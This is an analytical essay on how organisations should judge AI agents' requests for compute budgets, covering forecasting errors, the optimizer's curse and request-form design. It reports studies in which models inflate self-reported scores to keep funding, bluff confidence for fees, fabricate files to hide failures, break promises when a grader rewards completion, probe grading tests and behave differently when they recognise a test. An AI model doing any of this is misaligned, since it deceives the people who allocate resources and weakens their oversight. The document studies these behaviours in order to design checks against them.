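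Token use also varies by chance. When the same agent did the same task four times, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. A range is therefore more useful than a single figure, but agents make their ranges too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) set a target that ranges should contain the actual total 90% of the time. The ranges that agents gave before starting contained it only 53% of the time, while those from a statistical model trained on past runs contained it 82% of the time. The model's single-figure forecasts were no better on average than the best alternative before the work began, but they had 28% less error once the work was under way.

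Making the forecast also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's prediction cost less than 6% as much as the task, but the predictions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. For small projects, an organisation could easily spend more on the request than on the work.

Agents, by contrast, tend to overestimate how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models to forecast their time on 222 tasks, then had them do the tasks without a time limit. The forecasts were too high for 63% of tasks with Claude Fable 5.1, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 83% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Earlier that year, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated their time by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. The models seem to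 have learned how long such work takes people.

Unlike the padding on shared computers, these overestimates were not a precaution against a time limit. So an honest agent might ask for too few tokens and too many machine hours in the same request. An approver who cuts every figure by the same percentage would then make the token shortage worse.

### Recognising failure too late

A poor forecast does less damage if the agent notices early that a project is failing. *BAGEN* tested whether agents do this, using five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, information searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers replayed recorded runs and asked for a new estimate at every turn. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimates were too low more often than too high. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, the models still answered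 more than 70% of the time that they could finish. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings were useful. The researchers calculated that ending each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues found no such useful signal in falling confidence, perhaps because a flat statement that a task is impossible is a stronger sign of failure than a gradual loss of confidence.

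Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 100 projects cost 1,000 credits each, all of it for tokens, and half would succeed. With the least favourable figures, stopping early saves 28% of the 50,000 credits spent on failures, or 14,000 credits, but loses 4.2 successes. If a success is worth 2,000 credits, the lost successes are worth 8,400 credits, which is less than the saving, so the rule is worthwhile. If a success is worth 4,000 credits, they are worth 16,800, and it would be better to let every project run.

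### Disappointment without bias

Choosing the requests with the best forecasts can make results fall short of those forecasts even when the agents are honest, as it does with honest managers. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this shortfall can be substantial.

Suppose five projects would each return 10%. The agents' estimates have normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −10% and 30%. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

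average highest estimate = 10% + 1.16 × 20 points ≈ 33%

The approver funds a project estimated at 33% but gets 10%. The gap grows with the number of projects proposed. The highest estimate averages about 47% among 20 projects and about 60% among 100.

This example is extreme because the projects are equally good, so the ranking reflects only error. When some projects are better than others, the disappointment is smaller, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their original figures. The ranking is then also useful, since the highest estimate more often belongs to a good project.

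Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the approver would have expected without it. Suppose true returns vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimate should then get a weight of 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. A stated return of 50% becomes 10% + 0.2 × 40 points = 18%, which is below a 20% hurdle. Estimates from a less reliable agent get a lower weight, so the adjustment can also change which project ranks first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal, so picking the right project may require a different correction from predicting its return.

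The calculation assumes that errors average zero, but the agents' errors in these studies do not. If all five agents also overstated their returns by 30 points, the highest estimate would average 63% for the same 10% project. To correct that estimate, the approver would need to know how far off the agents' estimates are on average and how much they vary, which requires a record of past forecasts and results.

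## Whether AI agents exaggerate when the estimate decides their budget

The overconfidence described so far appeared in agents that had nothing to gain from it. If an organisation funds projects based on the returns its agents predict, the agents gain from higher estimates, and their estimates may rise further. In tests, some models inflate a figure when the prompt gives them a goal that a higher figure would help them achieve. Researchers know much less about agents without such a goal, so it matters what could lead an agent to seek a bigger budget.

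### Where a motive could come from

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the economic theory of delegation applies to AI agents as well as to managers. The theory assumes a subordinate who knows things the boss doesn't and wants something different. Agents clearly have private information. The paper's evidence that their goals differ comes partly from tests in which models learned that they were about to be replaced. An agent that files a budget request usually faces no such threat, so any motive to exaggerate would have to come from somewhere else.

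The simplest source of a motive to exaggerate is the prompt. An organisation that tells an agent to maximise the data team's output has given it a reason to win credits for that team, much as a firm does when it puts someone in charge of a division. But a manager also has ambitions that head office can't see, such as status or a better job elsewhere, whereas anyone in the organisation can read the agent's prompt, and rewriting one sentence of it may be enough to remove the motive.

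Training could give an agent a motive to exaggerate that no prompt mentions. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing tasks and let it request its own budget. Asking for 1,500 credits instead of 1,000 raises its chance of finishing from 50% to 60%. If a finished task earns one point and no points are deducted for credits, the larger request earns 0.1 points more on average, so training will reinforce whatever claims get it approved. Deducting more than 0.0002 points per credit (0.1 / 500) would remove the advantage. Inderst and Klein's managers face a similar incentive, but they know why a high forecast benefits them, while an agent might only have learned a habit of asking for more.

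An organisation can also create a bias by choosing which agents to keep. Suppose every project in the running example has a 60% chance of success, but half the agents habitually say 70% and the other half 50%. The optimists then state a return of 40% and the others state zero, so a 20% hurdle funds only the optimists. If the organisation copies the agents that won funding and retires the rest, it will soon have only optimists, even though no agent changed an estimate to win funding. Firms also favour managers who win capital when they decide promotions, but they can't copy those managers as an organisation can copy its agents.

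Researchers have begun to build this process into simulations. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents earn currency by answering arithmetic problems, and new agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replace those that go bankrupt. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to a contest for funding. Two agents with private information about their own abilities compete for a client's work and refine their strategies over several rounds. Deception emerged across 50 such scenarios and six models. Competition can favour low figures as well as high ones. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the model GPT-OSS-120B priced its bids well below its main rivals' and won 93% of them. An organisation that ranks requests by return would likewise favour agents that state low costs, even if they can't keep to them.

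Agents may also exaggerate because they imitate human writing. Models learn from grant applications, business plans and sales pitches, and an agent that writes a funding proposal may reproduce their optimism along with their format. The time forecasts that seemed to reflect how long people take suggest that models do carry human figures over to their own work. Unlike a manager, an agent that exaggerates by imitation isn't trying to get anything, so asking it for a probability instead of a proposal might be enough to avoid the problem.

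Finally, a human user may want the money. An employee whose project depends on the credits can tell an agent to make the strongest possible case, and the request then reflects all the motives a manager usually has. The agent may not go as far as its user would like. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in negotiations where one side knew more than the other. According to a model that judged the transcripts, the better-informed agents rarely lied outright, but they consistently misled the other side or withheld useful information. A second judge found outright lies more often. Such an agent might refuse to invent a success rate but still leave out failed trials.

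### Goals that favour a higher number

Prompts are the easiest of these sources to study, because a researcher can change the goal and keep everything else the same. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues showed eight models a value between 0 and 1 and asked each to send a message about it. The recipient wanted to act on the true value, but the model's payoff was highest if the recipient acted on a value a fixed amount higher (0.01 to 0.12).

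The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly reported the true value plus that amount. When the amount was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. When the amount was zero, the models reported the truth. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff.

Adding a constant is a mild form of exaggeration. A recipient who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the model gains nothing. Economic theory predicts that a self-interested adviser would be vague instead. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the adviser would reveal only which of two ranges contained the value. A constant addition also leaves an agent's own requests in the right order. But the approver has to know the size of the addition to correct for it, and agents with different goals will add different amounts. The models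 sent single messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would add more after learning that the recipient subtracts the bias.

Exaggeration does more damage when the agent only needs to clear a threshold. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told the model gpt-oss-120b that its chance of success on a task was either 85% or 15%. The model then reported one of these figures to a user, who could hire it or do the work without it. The model earned a fee if hired, whether or not it succeeded. It reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%, and it almost never understated its chance.

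In a second test, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its chances of being correct. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. This is close to a comparison between two copies of an agent, only one of which has a budget at stake, so the extra 9.6 points fit the definition of inflation.

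The estimates also became less useful for telling good answers from bad ones. Outside the game, the model's average confidence was 28.5 points higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. Inside the game, the difference was 13.9 points. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. This is probably because the model has to raise its confidence to win the fee when it is unlikely to be right, but has little room to raise it when it is likely to be right. A hurdle rate would give agents the same incentive, and an approver could not undo the effect by subtracting a fixed number from their estimates.

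Arghal and colleagues also explain why trust alone doesn't keep such an agent honest. If users assume that an agent reports truthfully, they will blame a failure on bad luck. A false claim then doesn't hurt the agent's reputation, so the agent has a reason to make one. They calculated that, given the behaviour they measured, a user who takes the agent's reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains from using it. Knowing exactly how often the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because bluffing removes information from the reports.

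The prompt told gpt-oss-120b to maximise its payoff, called it "strategic" and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, so these results don't show that the model would bluff without such prompting. The rate of bluffing also changed with the wording of the prompt. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that agents state higher confidence when the system selects among them by stated confidence alone.

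### A self-evaluation with a budget at stake

A 2026 experiment by a single researcher is closer to a divisional manager's situation. OpenAI's GPT-5 played the head of strategic analysis for a company's US projects group, which competed for money with the international projects group. Each group had $3 million. In the prompt, the researcher gave GPT-5 the long-term goal of prioritising US interests and asked it for a self-evaluation that included the group's performance score. According to private data, the true score was 71.3%. GPT-5 could work out from other information that the budget decision would favour its group only if it reported a score of at least 90%.

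The researcher changed the amount at stake and ran each version 50 times. The approximate shares of runs in which GPT-5 inflated the score were as follows:

| Amount at stake | To avoid losing it | To gain it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28% | 2% |
| $1.5 million | 40% | 12% |
| $2 million | 44% | 14% |
| $2.5 million | 60% | 20% |
| $3 million | 64% | 20% |

GPT-5 never inflated the score when the budget was going to stay the same, or when its group was about to lose all $3 million but nothing suggested that the score would affect the decision. It is therefore unlikely that the role or the threat of a cut was enough to produce the false scores. GPT-5 seems to have inflated the number because doing so would help its group keep its funding.

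The difference between losses and gains is too large to be chance. With 50 runs, the true rates are probably between 50% and 76% for the observed 64%, and between 11% and 33% for the observed 20%. The difference might still arise because losing a million harms an organisation more than gaining a million helps it. But halving and doubling a budget are proportionally equal changes, and GPT-5 inflated its estimate in 40% of runs to prevent the halving and in 20% to obtain the doubling.

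In another version, the group would end up with $4 million if GPT-5 lied and $3 million if it didn't, regardless of how much it started with. GPT-5 lied in 26% of runs when the group started with $4 million and 2% when it started with $3 million. People tend to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, and the model may have learned this from human writing. It may instead have learned that people more easily excuse a lie told to avoid a loss. In either case, an organisation should probably check requests to continue a project more carefully than requests to start one, especially since agents rarely find mistakes in their own earlier work.

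Some of the inflated scores were plain lies, but in about half of the runs the researcher reviewed, GPT-5 invented an "adjusted" or "blended" score. An approver who asks how the agent calculated a figure would have a better chance of catching these.

Claude Sonnet 4 inflated its figures more often than GPT-5. In some runs it reported a false figure just below the threshold, such as 89.6%, which was still too low to save the budget. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did not show the effect. Better training could explain this, but Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that it was in a constructed test, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

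The experiment used one scenario and one goal, set by the prompt. GPT-5 was also reporting a past result that somebody could check. A forecast is harder to disprove, so agents might be more likely to exaggerate it.

### Traders who rarely misreported

*Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) reports a very different result from a simulated trading firm in which every member ran on the model Llama-3.3-70B. Two traders received private hints about the market, took positions and reported them to a manager, who could not see the actual positions. According to their prompts, the firm evaluated the traders on their individual profit, budget and rank.

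In one version, the manager divided a fixed pot of capital between the traders after reading their reports. The traders misreported their positions in only 4 of 1,200 decisions. In the other version, a fixed rule set their budgets according to what they had actually done, so they could not gain capital by misreporting. They misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions in that version. If the traders had misreported to win capital, they should have done so more often in the first version. The counts include every mismatch between reported and real positions, so some may have been mistakes.

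The result shows that competition for a budget doesn't automatically make agents lie. It is weaker evidence that they will stay honest when lying would get them a larger budget, because Zhang and colleagues did not establish that it would in their firm. Only three misreports were followed by a decision about capital, and on average the trader's capital fell slightly. It is also unclear which false position would have impressed the manager, whereas GPT-5 could work out that it needed 90%. The traders all ran on one older model, which may have been less able to find a useful lie or less inclined to look for one.

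If this difference explains the results, publishing a hurdle rate could encourage agents to inflate their estimates, because they would know exactly how high the estimates must be. None of these experiments tested this by running the same agents with and without a visible threshold.

When an approver ranks requests, a misreporting rate that looks negligible in a simulation could affect a good part of a real budget. Suppose 200 agents apply for credits, four of them inflate their estimates, and the organisation funds the 20 with the highest estimates. If inflation lifts all four into that group, they account for 2% of the requests but 20% of the funded projects.

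Agents also mislead their superiors when no budget depends on it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles in the environment. The agents typically hid their failure by guessing results, switching to a different source when they couldn't reach the right one, or fabricating files. Changing the prompt reduced this only somewhat. A funded agent could behave the same way when reporting how its project went. A plausible cause is training that rewards work for looking complete, which could lead to this behaviour even if the agent has no desire for money.

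### What training can add

If training is a source of exaggeration, models should misrepresent more after they learn to win people over. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for about a thousand electronic products, and 20 simulated customers chose between the pitches for each product. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought.

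The customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, like an approver who reads a proposal but not the agent's log. Depending on the training method, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.27% or 1.43% for Qwen, and from 2.28% to 2.41% or 2.60% for Llama. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

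These increases are small, and Llama's was smaller than the variation between repeated measurements of the untrained model. Misrepresentation also doesn't seem to have been the main reason trained pitches won. It rose most for Qwen, whose trained pitches won barely more than half of their contests against untrained ones. Llama's trained pitches won about 56%, and human readers preferred them at almost the same rate.

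The results for other kinds of writing were mixed. Training on social media posts raised the share of Qwen's posts that spread false information from 1.66% to 4.79%, but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou repeated the work with different simulated people, misrepresentation in sales rose again, but false information in election messages did not change on average. Training to win approval appears to increase exaggeration in some cases but not all. An organisation that trained its agents on requests that had won funding would be training them in a similar way, with its own approvers as the audience.

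Developers often use an automated grader to score a model's work during training. The model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this more general effect of training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

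They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
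|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one test, the model could falsify reports to a regulator. By late in training, its honesty there also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

An agent like the late version would state whichever forecast it expected to score well, so it would have no fixed tendency to inflate. That forecast would often be high if its training had rewarded finished projects, but it could be honest if training had rewarded accurate forecasts. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Many people in laboratory experiments hold back from lying even when they would gain from it, so incentives might affect such an agent's honesty more than a manager's, in either direction.

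The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and none of the copies asked for resources. Safety training might also weaken the effect. But released models also sometimes pursue a score in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests used to grade its work.

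### From tests to real budgets

Together, these experiments show that models can inflate a number to serve a goal, and that GPT-5 did so selectively, when the number could help. None measured how often a working agent overstates the return on its own project to win real credits. The rates of 64% and 0.3% come from different models in different artificial situations, so neither is a good forecast for a company's agents.

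Agents could inflate real requests less than they did in the budget experiment, because most agents' prompts don't set one part of the company against another or reveal the exact figure that will win the money. They could also inflate them more, because an organisation may repeat the process for months, copy the agents that win, and let employees with their own interests write the instructions. A single experiment with a fixed prompt can't measure the effects of those pressures.

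Newer models can recognise tests, which makes the question harder to settle in a laboratory. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its users as a test and wrote the code the users would prefer. They picked the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it makes GPT-5.5's good behaviour in the budget experiment harder to interpret.

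An organisation could get better evidence by running the two-copy comparison on its own requests, with a budget at stake for only one copy. Suppose the difference between the copies' estimates has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of five points, at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation would need about this many projects:

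(2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 125

About 31 projects would be enough to detect a rise of ten points. A company whose agents file hundreds of requests a day could run this test within a day on real files, which give the agents little reason to suspect an experiment. The organisation has to compare estimates with results to find optimism that training or selection has made habitual.

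## Designing the request and choosing who judges it

An agent may overstate its chance of success, either by mistake or deliberately, and an approver who sees only the estimate can't tell which. A good request form also has the agent commit to things that someone else can check, preferably before the agent has used much of what it requested.

### Six fields for the form

The first field should describe the deliverable as a test that someone other than the agent can run, such as "Process last month's records in under 40 minutes without errors." A vague goal like "Improve the data pipeline" leaves the agent to decide whether it has succeeded.

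In Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly changed a piece of work, while simulated users it could not reach showed whether each change helped. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes made no difference or made things worse. A second model then judged the changes after reading all the work, each change and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success could be checked from the work itself, the same judge accepted no false progress. This was a small pilot, so the percentages are rough, but a checkable deliverable seems to help more than a stronger judge.

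The second field is the agent's estimated token use, given as a range to show the approver how uncertain the estimate is. Bai and colleagues found that agents usually underestimate their token use, and ranges are often wrong too. In *BAGEN*, they contained the actual remaining token use between 7% and 44% of the time on successful software repairs, depending on the model. An agent can avoid such misses by giving a range too wide to be useful. When the researchers trained a small model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% of them contained the actual figure, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

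An approver can discourage wide ranges by calculating the return from the top of the range. Suppose the agent in the running example estimates that its project will use 800 to 1,400 credits and has an expected value of 1,500. The return is 88% at the bottom of the range but only 7% at the top. To discourage ranges that are too low, the organisation can pause the project when its usage reaches the top of the range. A pause is better than a hard stop because hard stops led users of shared computers to pad their estimates.

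The third field is the chance of success, and the question asked just before it may affect the estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it when making the estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

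The form could therefore ask how often similar projects have succeeded before asking about this one. In a study that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students rated their future performance 20% lower if they had first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. It is less clear that this would work on agents, because the models that chose programming contracts in a simulated business never fully corrected their overconfidence, even after seeing their own failures.

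The fourth field, a first milestone, lets the approver release the grant in two parts. Suppose 100 projects cost 1,000 credits each, and 40 of them will deliver something worth 2,000 credits. Funding them all costs 100,000 credits and brings in 80,000, a loss of 20,000. Now suppose the approver first gives each project 200 credits to reach a milestone, and all 40 good projects and 20 of the 60 bad ones reach it. The organisation spends 20,000 credits on the first stage and 48,000 on finishing the remaining 60 projects, so it gains 12,000. But if 40 of the bad projects reach the milestone, total spending rises to 84,000 credits and the organisation loses 4,000. An agent that wants the second payment would prefer an easy milestone, so the approver should choose one that few failed projects have reached in the past.

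The fifth field is a stopping condition, such as "stop if the main test still fails after 600 credits". Software can enforce this without anyone's judgement. The alternative is to stop when the agent says the task is impossible. In *BAGEN*, this saved tokens but ended some runs that would have succeeded. The risk depends on the model. When questioned during runs that went on to succeed, GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" 6.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 2.2% of the time. Stopping early in this way saved almost no tokens on information searches, which usually ended before a warning could help.

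An agent that reaches its stopping condition may ask for more resources. The UK Treasury's rules for judging public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tell officials to ignore money they have already spent and can't recover. If an agent has used 900 credits and wants another 300, the approver should consider only what the additional 300 would achieve.

In the last field, the agent states what it could achieve with a smaller grant. *The Green Book 2026* similarly requires officials to compare their preferred option with a bare minimum, a less ambitious version and a more ambitious one. Suppose success is worth 2,000 credits, and the agent has a 75% chance of success with 1,000 credits and a 65% chance with 600. The full request shows a 50% return, but the extra 400 credits add only 10 points to the chance of success. Those 10 points are worth 200 credits, half of what the agent spends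 to gain them. The comparison also survives some overconfidence, because if the agent overstates both chances by 30 points, the difference between them is still 10 points.

Approvers can verify some of these fields much sooner than others:

| Field | When an approver can verify it |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | Before funding, whether the test can run; at the end, whether the work passes it |
| Cost range | At the end, from usage records |
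| Chance of success | Only over many projects |
| First milestone | After a small part of the spending |
| Stopping condition | At any time, if it refers to spending or a test |
| What a smaller grant would buy | Rarely, because the organisation normally funds only one version |

### Money or physical units

An agent could state what it needs in money or in GPU-hours, tokens and hours of staff time. The choice of unit may affect how honest people are. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, Church, Kuang and Liu (2019) asked 81 students to play managers who needed steel for their division. Each student knew the real cost, between $1,000 and $1,500. Head office knew only this range and paid whatever the student requested, and the student kept 10% of any excess. Some students reported the cost in dollars, and others reported the weight of steel in pounds, at a known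 price of $1 a pound, so the same number had the same consequences in both groups.

The researchers scored each report like this:

honesty = 1 − (reported − actual) / (1,500 − actual)

A truthful report scores 1, and the largest possible exaggeration scores 0. Students who reported in pounds averaged 0.26, while those who reported in dollars averaged 0.07. If the real cost was $1,200, these scores correspond to requests of 1,422 pounds and $1,479. Reporting in pounds reduced the padding by about a fifth, but students still padded their requests by most of the amount they could.

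The difference disappeared when students received their share as tokens, which they exchanged for cash in another room. Both groups then had an average score of 0.12. Church and colleagues suggest that reporting in dollars makes people think about their own gain, while being paid in tokens makes a false report feel less like taking money. The groups had 17 to 24 students each and scores varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

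Neither explanation clearly applies to an AI agent, which doesn't keep the excess for itself. An agent might still pick up the human habit from its training data. An organisation could check by asking some copies of an agent for a figure in credits and others for one in GPU-hours. A more certain advantage of physical units is that an approver can compare them directly with usage records. The organisation also knows its own prices, so it can convert the quantities into credits itself and remove one source of error.

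### Letting the agent decide

If agents could tell when further spending wasn't worthwhile, an organisation would hardly need a separate approver. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) describes a series of tests of this ability. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents can't control their own spending.

In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on programming tasks, each with a budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included the number of tokens remaining and a warning that the task would fail if they ran out. Across more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Telling agents that their score depended on using fewer tokens made no visible difference. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never called it in over 5,000 turns.

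Unlike a manager who lobbies for capital, the agent didn't ask for more tokens, even though it had a good reason and an easy way to do so. Ramp suggests that training has never rewarded models for managing their own resources, which is plausible but untested. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a recent model. For now, it would be safer for the software to present the request form automatically when the budget runs low than to rely on agents to ask.

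Ramp next made the agent choose between continuing and stopping when it reached the token limit. The agent extended its own run 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two choices neutrally. The wording alone made this difference. The agent had been told to finish the task and faced no penalty for continuing, so neither figure is evidence of greed. Ramp did not report how often these decisions were right, so the results can't show how much worse the agent is than a separate approver.

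### What a separate approver should see

In Ramp's next experiment, another model made the decision. It saw the task, the tokens used, the files changed and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's opinion of its own progress. It earned one point for approving a task that would succeed, nothing for approving one that would fail, and half a point for refusing in either case. It should therefore have approved whenever the chance of success was above 50%.

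Ramp used 100 tasks that had reached the token limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens. An approver that approved everything would have been right 50% of the time. The table shows how often six models were right when they had only this information about the work, and when Ramp added something to it:

| Approver | Work only | Told that about half succeed | Told the task's true probability | Given good advice | Given bad advice |
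|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 52% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 56% | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 60% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 62% | 100% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 61% | 100% | 90% | 34% |

Tossing a coin for each of 100 tasks would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly beat this when they judged from the work alone. GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the tasks that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail, so its approval didn't help predict which tasks would succeed.

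Even a modest ability to predict which tasks will succeed can make funding profitable, however. Suppose finishing each task costs 1,000 credits, a success is worth 2,000, and half the tasks would succeed, so funding everything breaks even. Opus 4.7 approved 72% of the tasks that would succeed and 38% of those that would fail. At those rates, about 65% of the tasks it approved would succeed, for a return of 31%.

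When Ramp supplied the true probability, every model made the right decision every time. The models can clearly compare a probability with a threshold, but they lack a good estimate of the probability. Ramp did not give them a false probability, but a model that relies so completely on the number it receives would probably also rely on an agent's inflated 75%.

The results for advice make this more worrying. Ramp added a short recommendation, either right or wrong, from "a colleague". GPT-5.4 Mini followed it almost every time. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 resisted bad advice best, partly because it tended to approve requests no matter what the colleague recommended.

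An agent's argument for its own project is advice from the party that wants the credits. The approver should therefore see the task, the test for the deliverable, the work so far, the usage records and a chance of success based on past results. The organisation should withhold the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, its case for funding and other people's recommendations, at least until the approver has made its own estimate. The approver may then miss something important that the agent knows but the files don't make obvious, such as why a failed test doesn't matter. The form could have a space for such facts, provided each one refers to a file or record the approver can open.

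An approver that can run the deliverable's test is better still. In Park and Choi's pilot, when real measurements decided which changes to keep, the agent did about as well whether it saw those measurements or only the decision (average results of 113 and 110). The benefit seems to have come from basing the decision on measurements, not from giving the agent more feedback.

The approver should probably also be a different model from the one doing the work, since two copies may miss the same problems. GPT-5.4 did worst of the six when it judged GPT-5.4's work from the files alone, though the experiment can't show whether this was the reason. Ramp tested no human approvers. A person might judge better, but would have time for only a few requests. Firms let managers spend below a threshold without approval. An organisation could set similar thresholds for agents, with a fixed rule for small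 requests, a model for larger ones and a person for the largest. The thresholds should apply to a project's total cost, so that an agent can't avoid review by splitting its request.

### Correcting a forecast with past results

An approver can get a better chance of success from the agent's track record. It looks up past projects that the agent rated at about 75%, counts how many succeeded and uses that share in place of the agent's figure. Suppose only 35% of them succeeded, a gap about as large as the one GPT-5.2-Codex showed on programming tasks. In the running example, the calculation becomes:

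expected value = 0.35 × 2,000 = 700 credits

corrected return = (700 − 1,000) / 1,000 = −30%

The agent claimed a 50% return, but the organisation should expect its 1,000 credits to produce only 700 credits of value. The correction is the same whether the agent made an honest error or inflated its estimate, so the approver doesn't need to know which happened.

The correction is unreliable when there are few past cases. If 7 of 20 projects succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%, so the return could be anything from −64% to 14%. With 35 successes in 100 projects, the range narrows to 26% to 45%, and the project would lose money at any rate in that range. When an agent has a short record, the approver can combine it with the average for all agents. If that average is 50% and the approver gives it the same weight as 10 past projects, an agent with one success in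 five has an estimated success rate of (1 + 5) / (5 + 10) = 40% instead of 20%.

An agent's errors on one type of task may be a poor guide to its errors on another. In *BAGEN*, small models that learned to estimate their token use on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on a different task. A new model version also makes the old record less useful. Here an organisation has an advantage over a firm with a new manager, because it can give the new model a sample of old projects and compare its estimates with its results. This uses tokens and GPU time, but it can produce a record within days.

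The correction also weakens if agents learn how it works. Suppose the approver turns a stated 75% into 35% and a stated 95% into 65%. A project needs a corrected chance of at least 60% to clear a 20% hurdle, so an agent that wants funding will write 95%. As weaker projects join that group, its success rate falls and the approver lowers the corrected figure, so the organisation doesn't overpay for long. But once every request says 95%, the approver can't use the number to tell good projects from bad ones.

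Managers can learn the discount from experience. An agent that starts each task without memory of earlier requests can't, unless the organisation trains it on past decisions, lets it read them or lets users describe the discount in its prompt. Leaving the discount out of the agent's files may therefore keep its estimates useful for longer.

### The same correction in public works

Governments have used a similar correction, called reference-class forecasting, for more than 20 years, mostly on the costs of public works. Planners choose a group of similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and use that distribution to forecast the new project. Flyvbjerg reports that transport projects exceeded their forecast costs by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

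Planners usually apply the correction by adding a percentage to the estimate, known as an uplift. According to figures in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 studies (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a rail project needs an uplift of 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to have a 90% chance. The UK made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003, and its *Green Book supplementary guidance* provides standard uplifts for officials who don't have better data. An approver in the same position can use the average for all agents.

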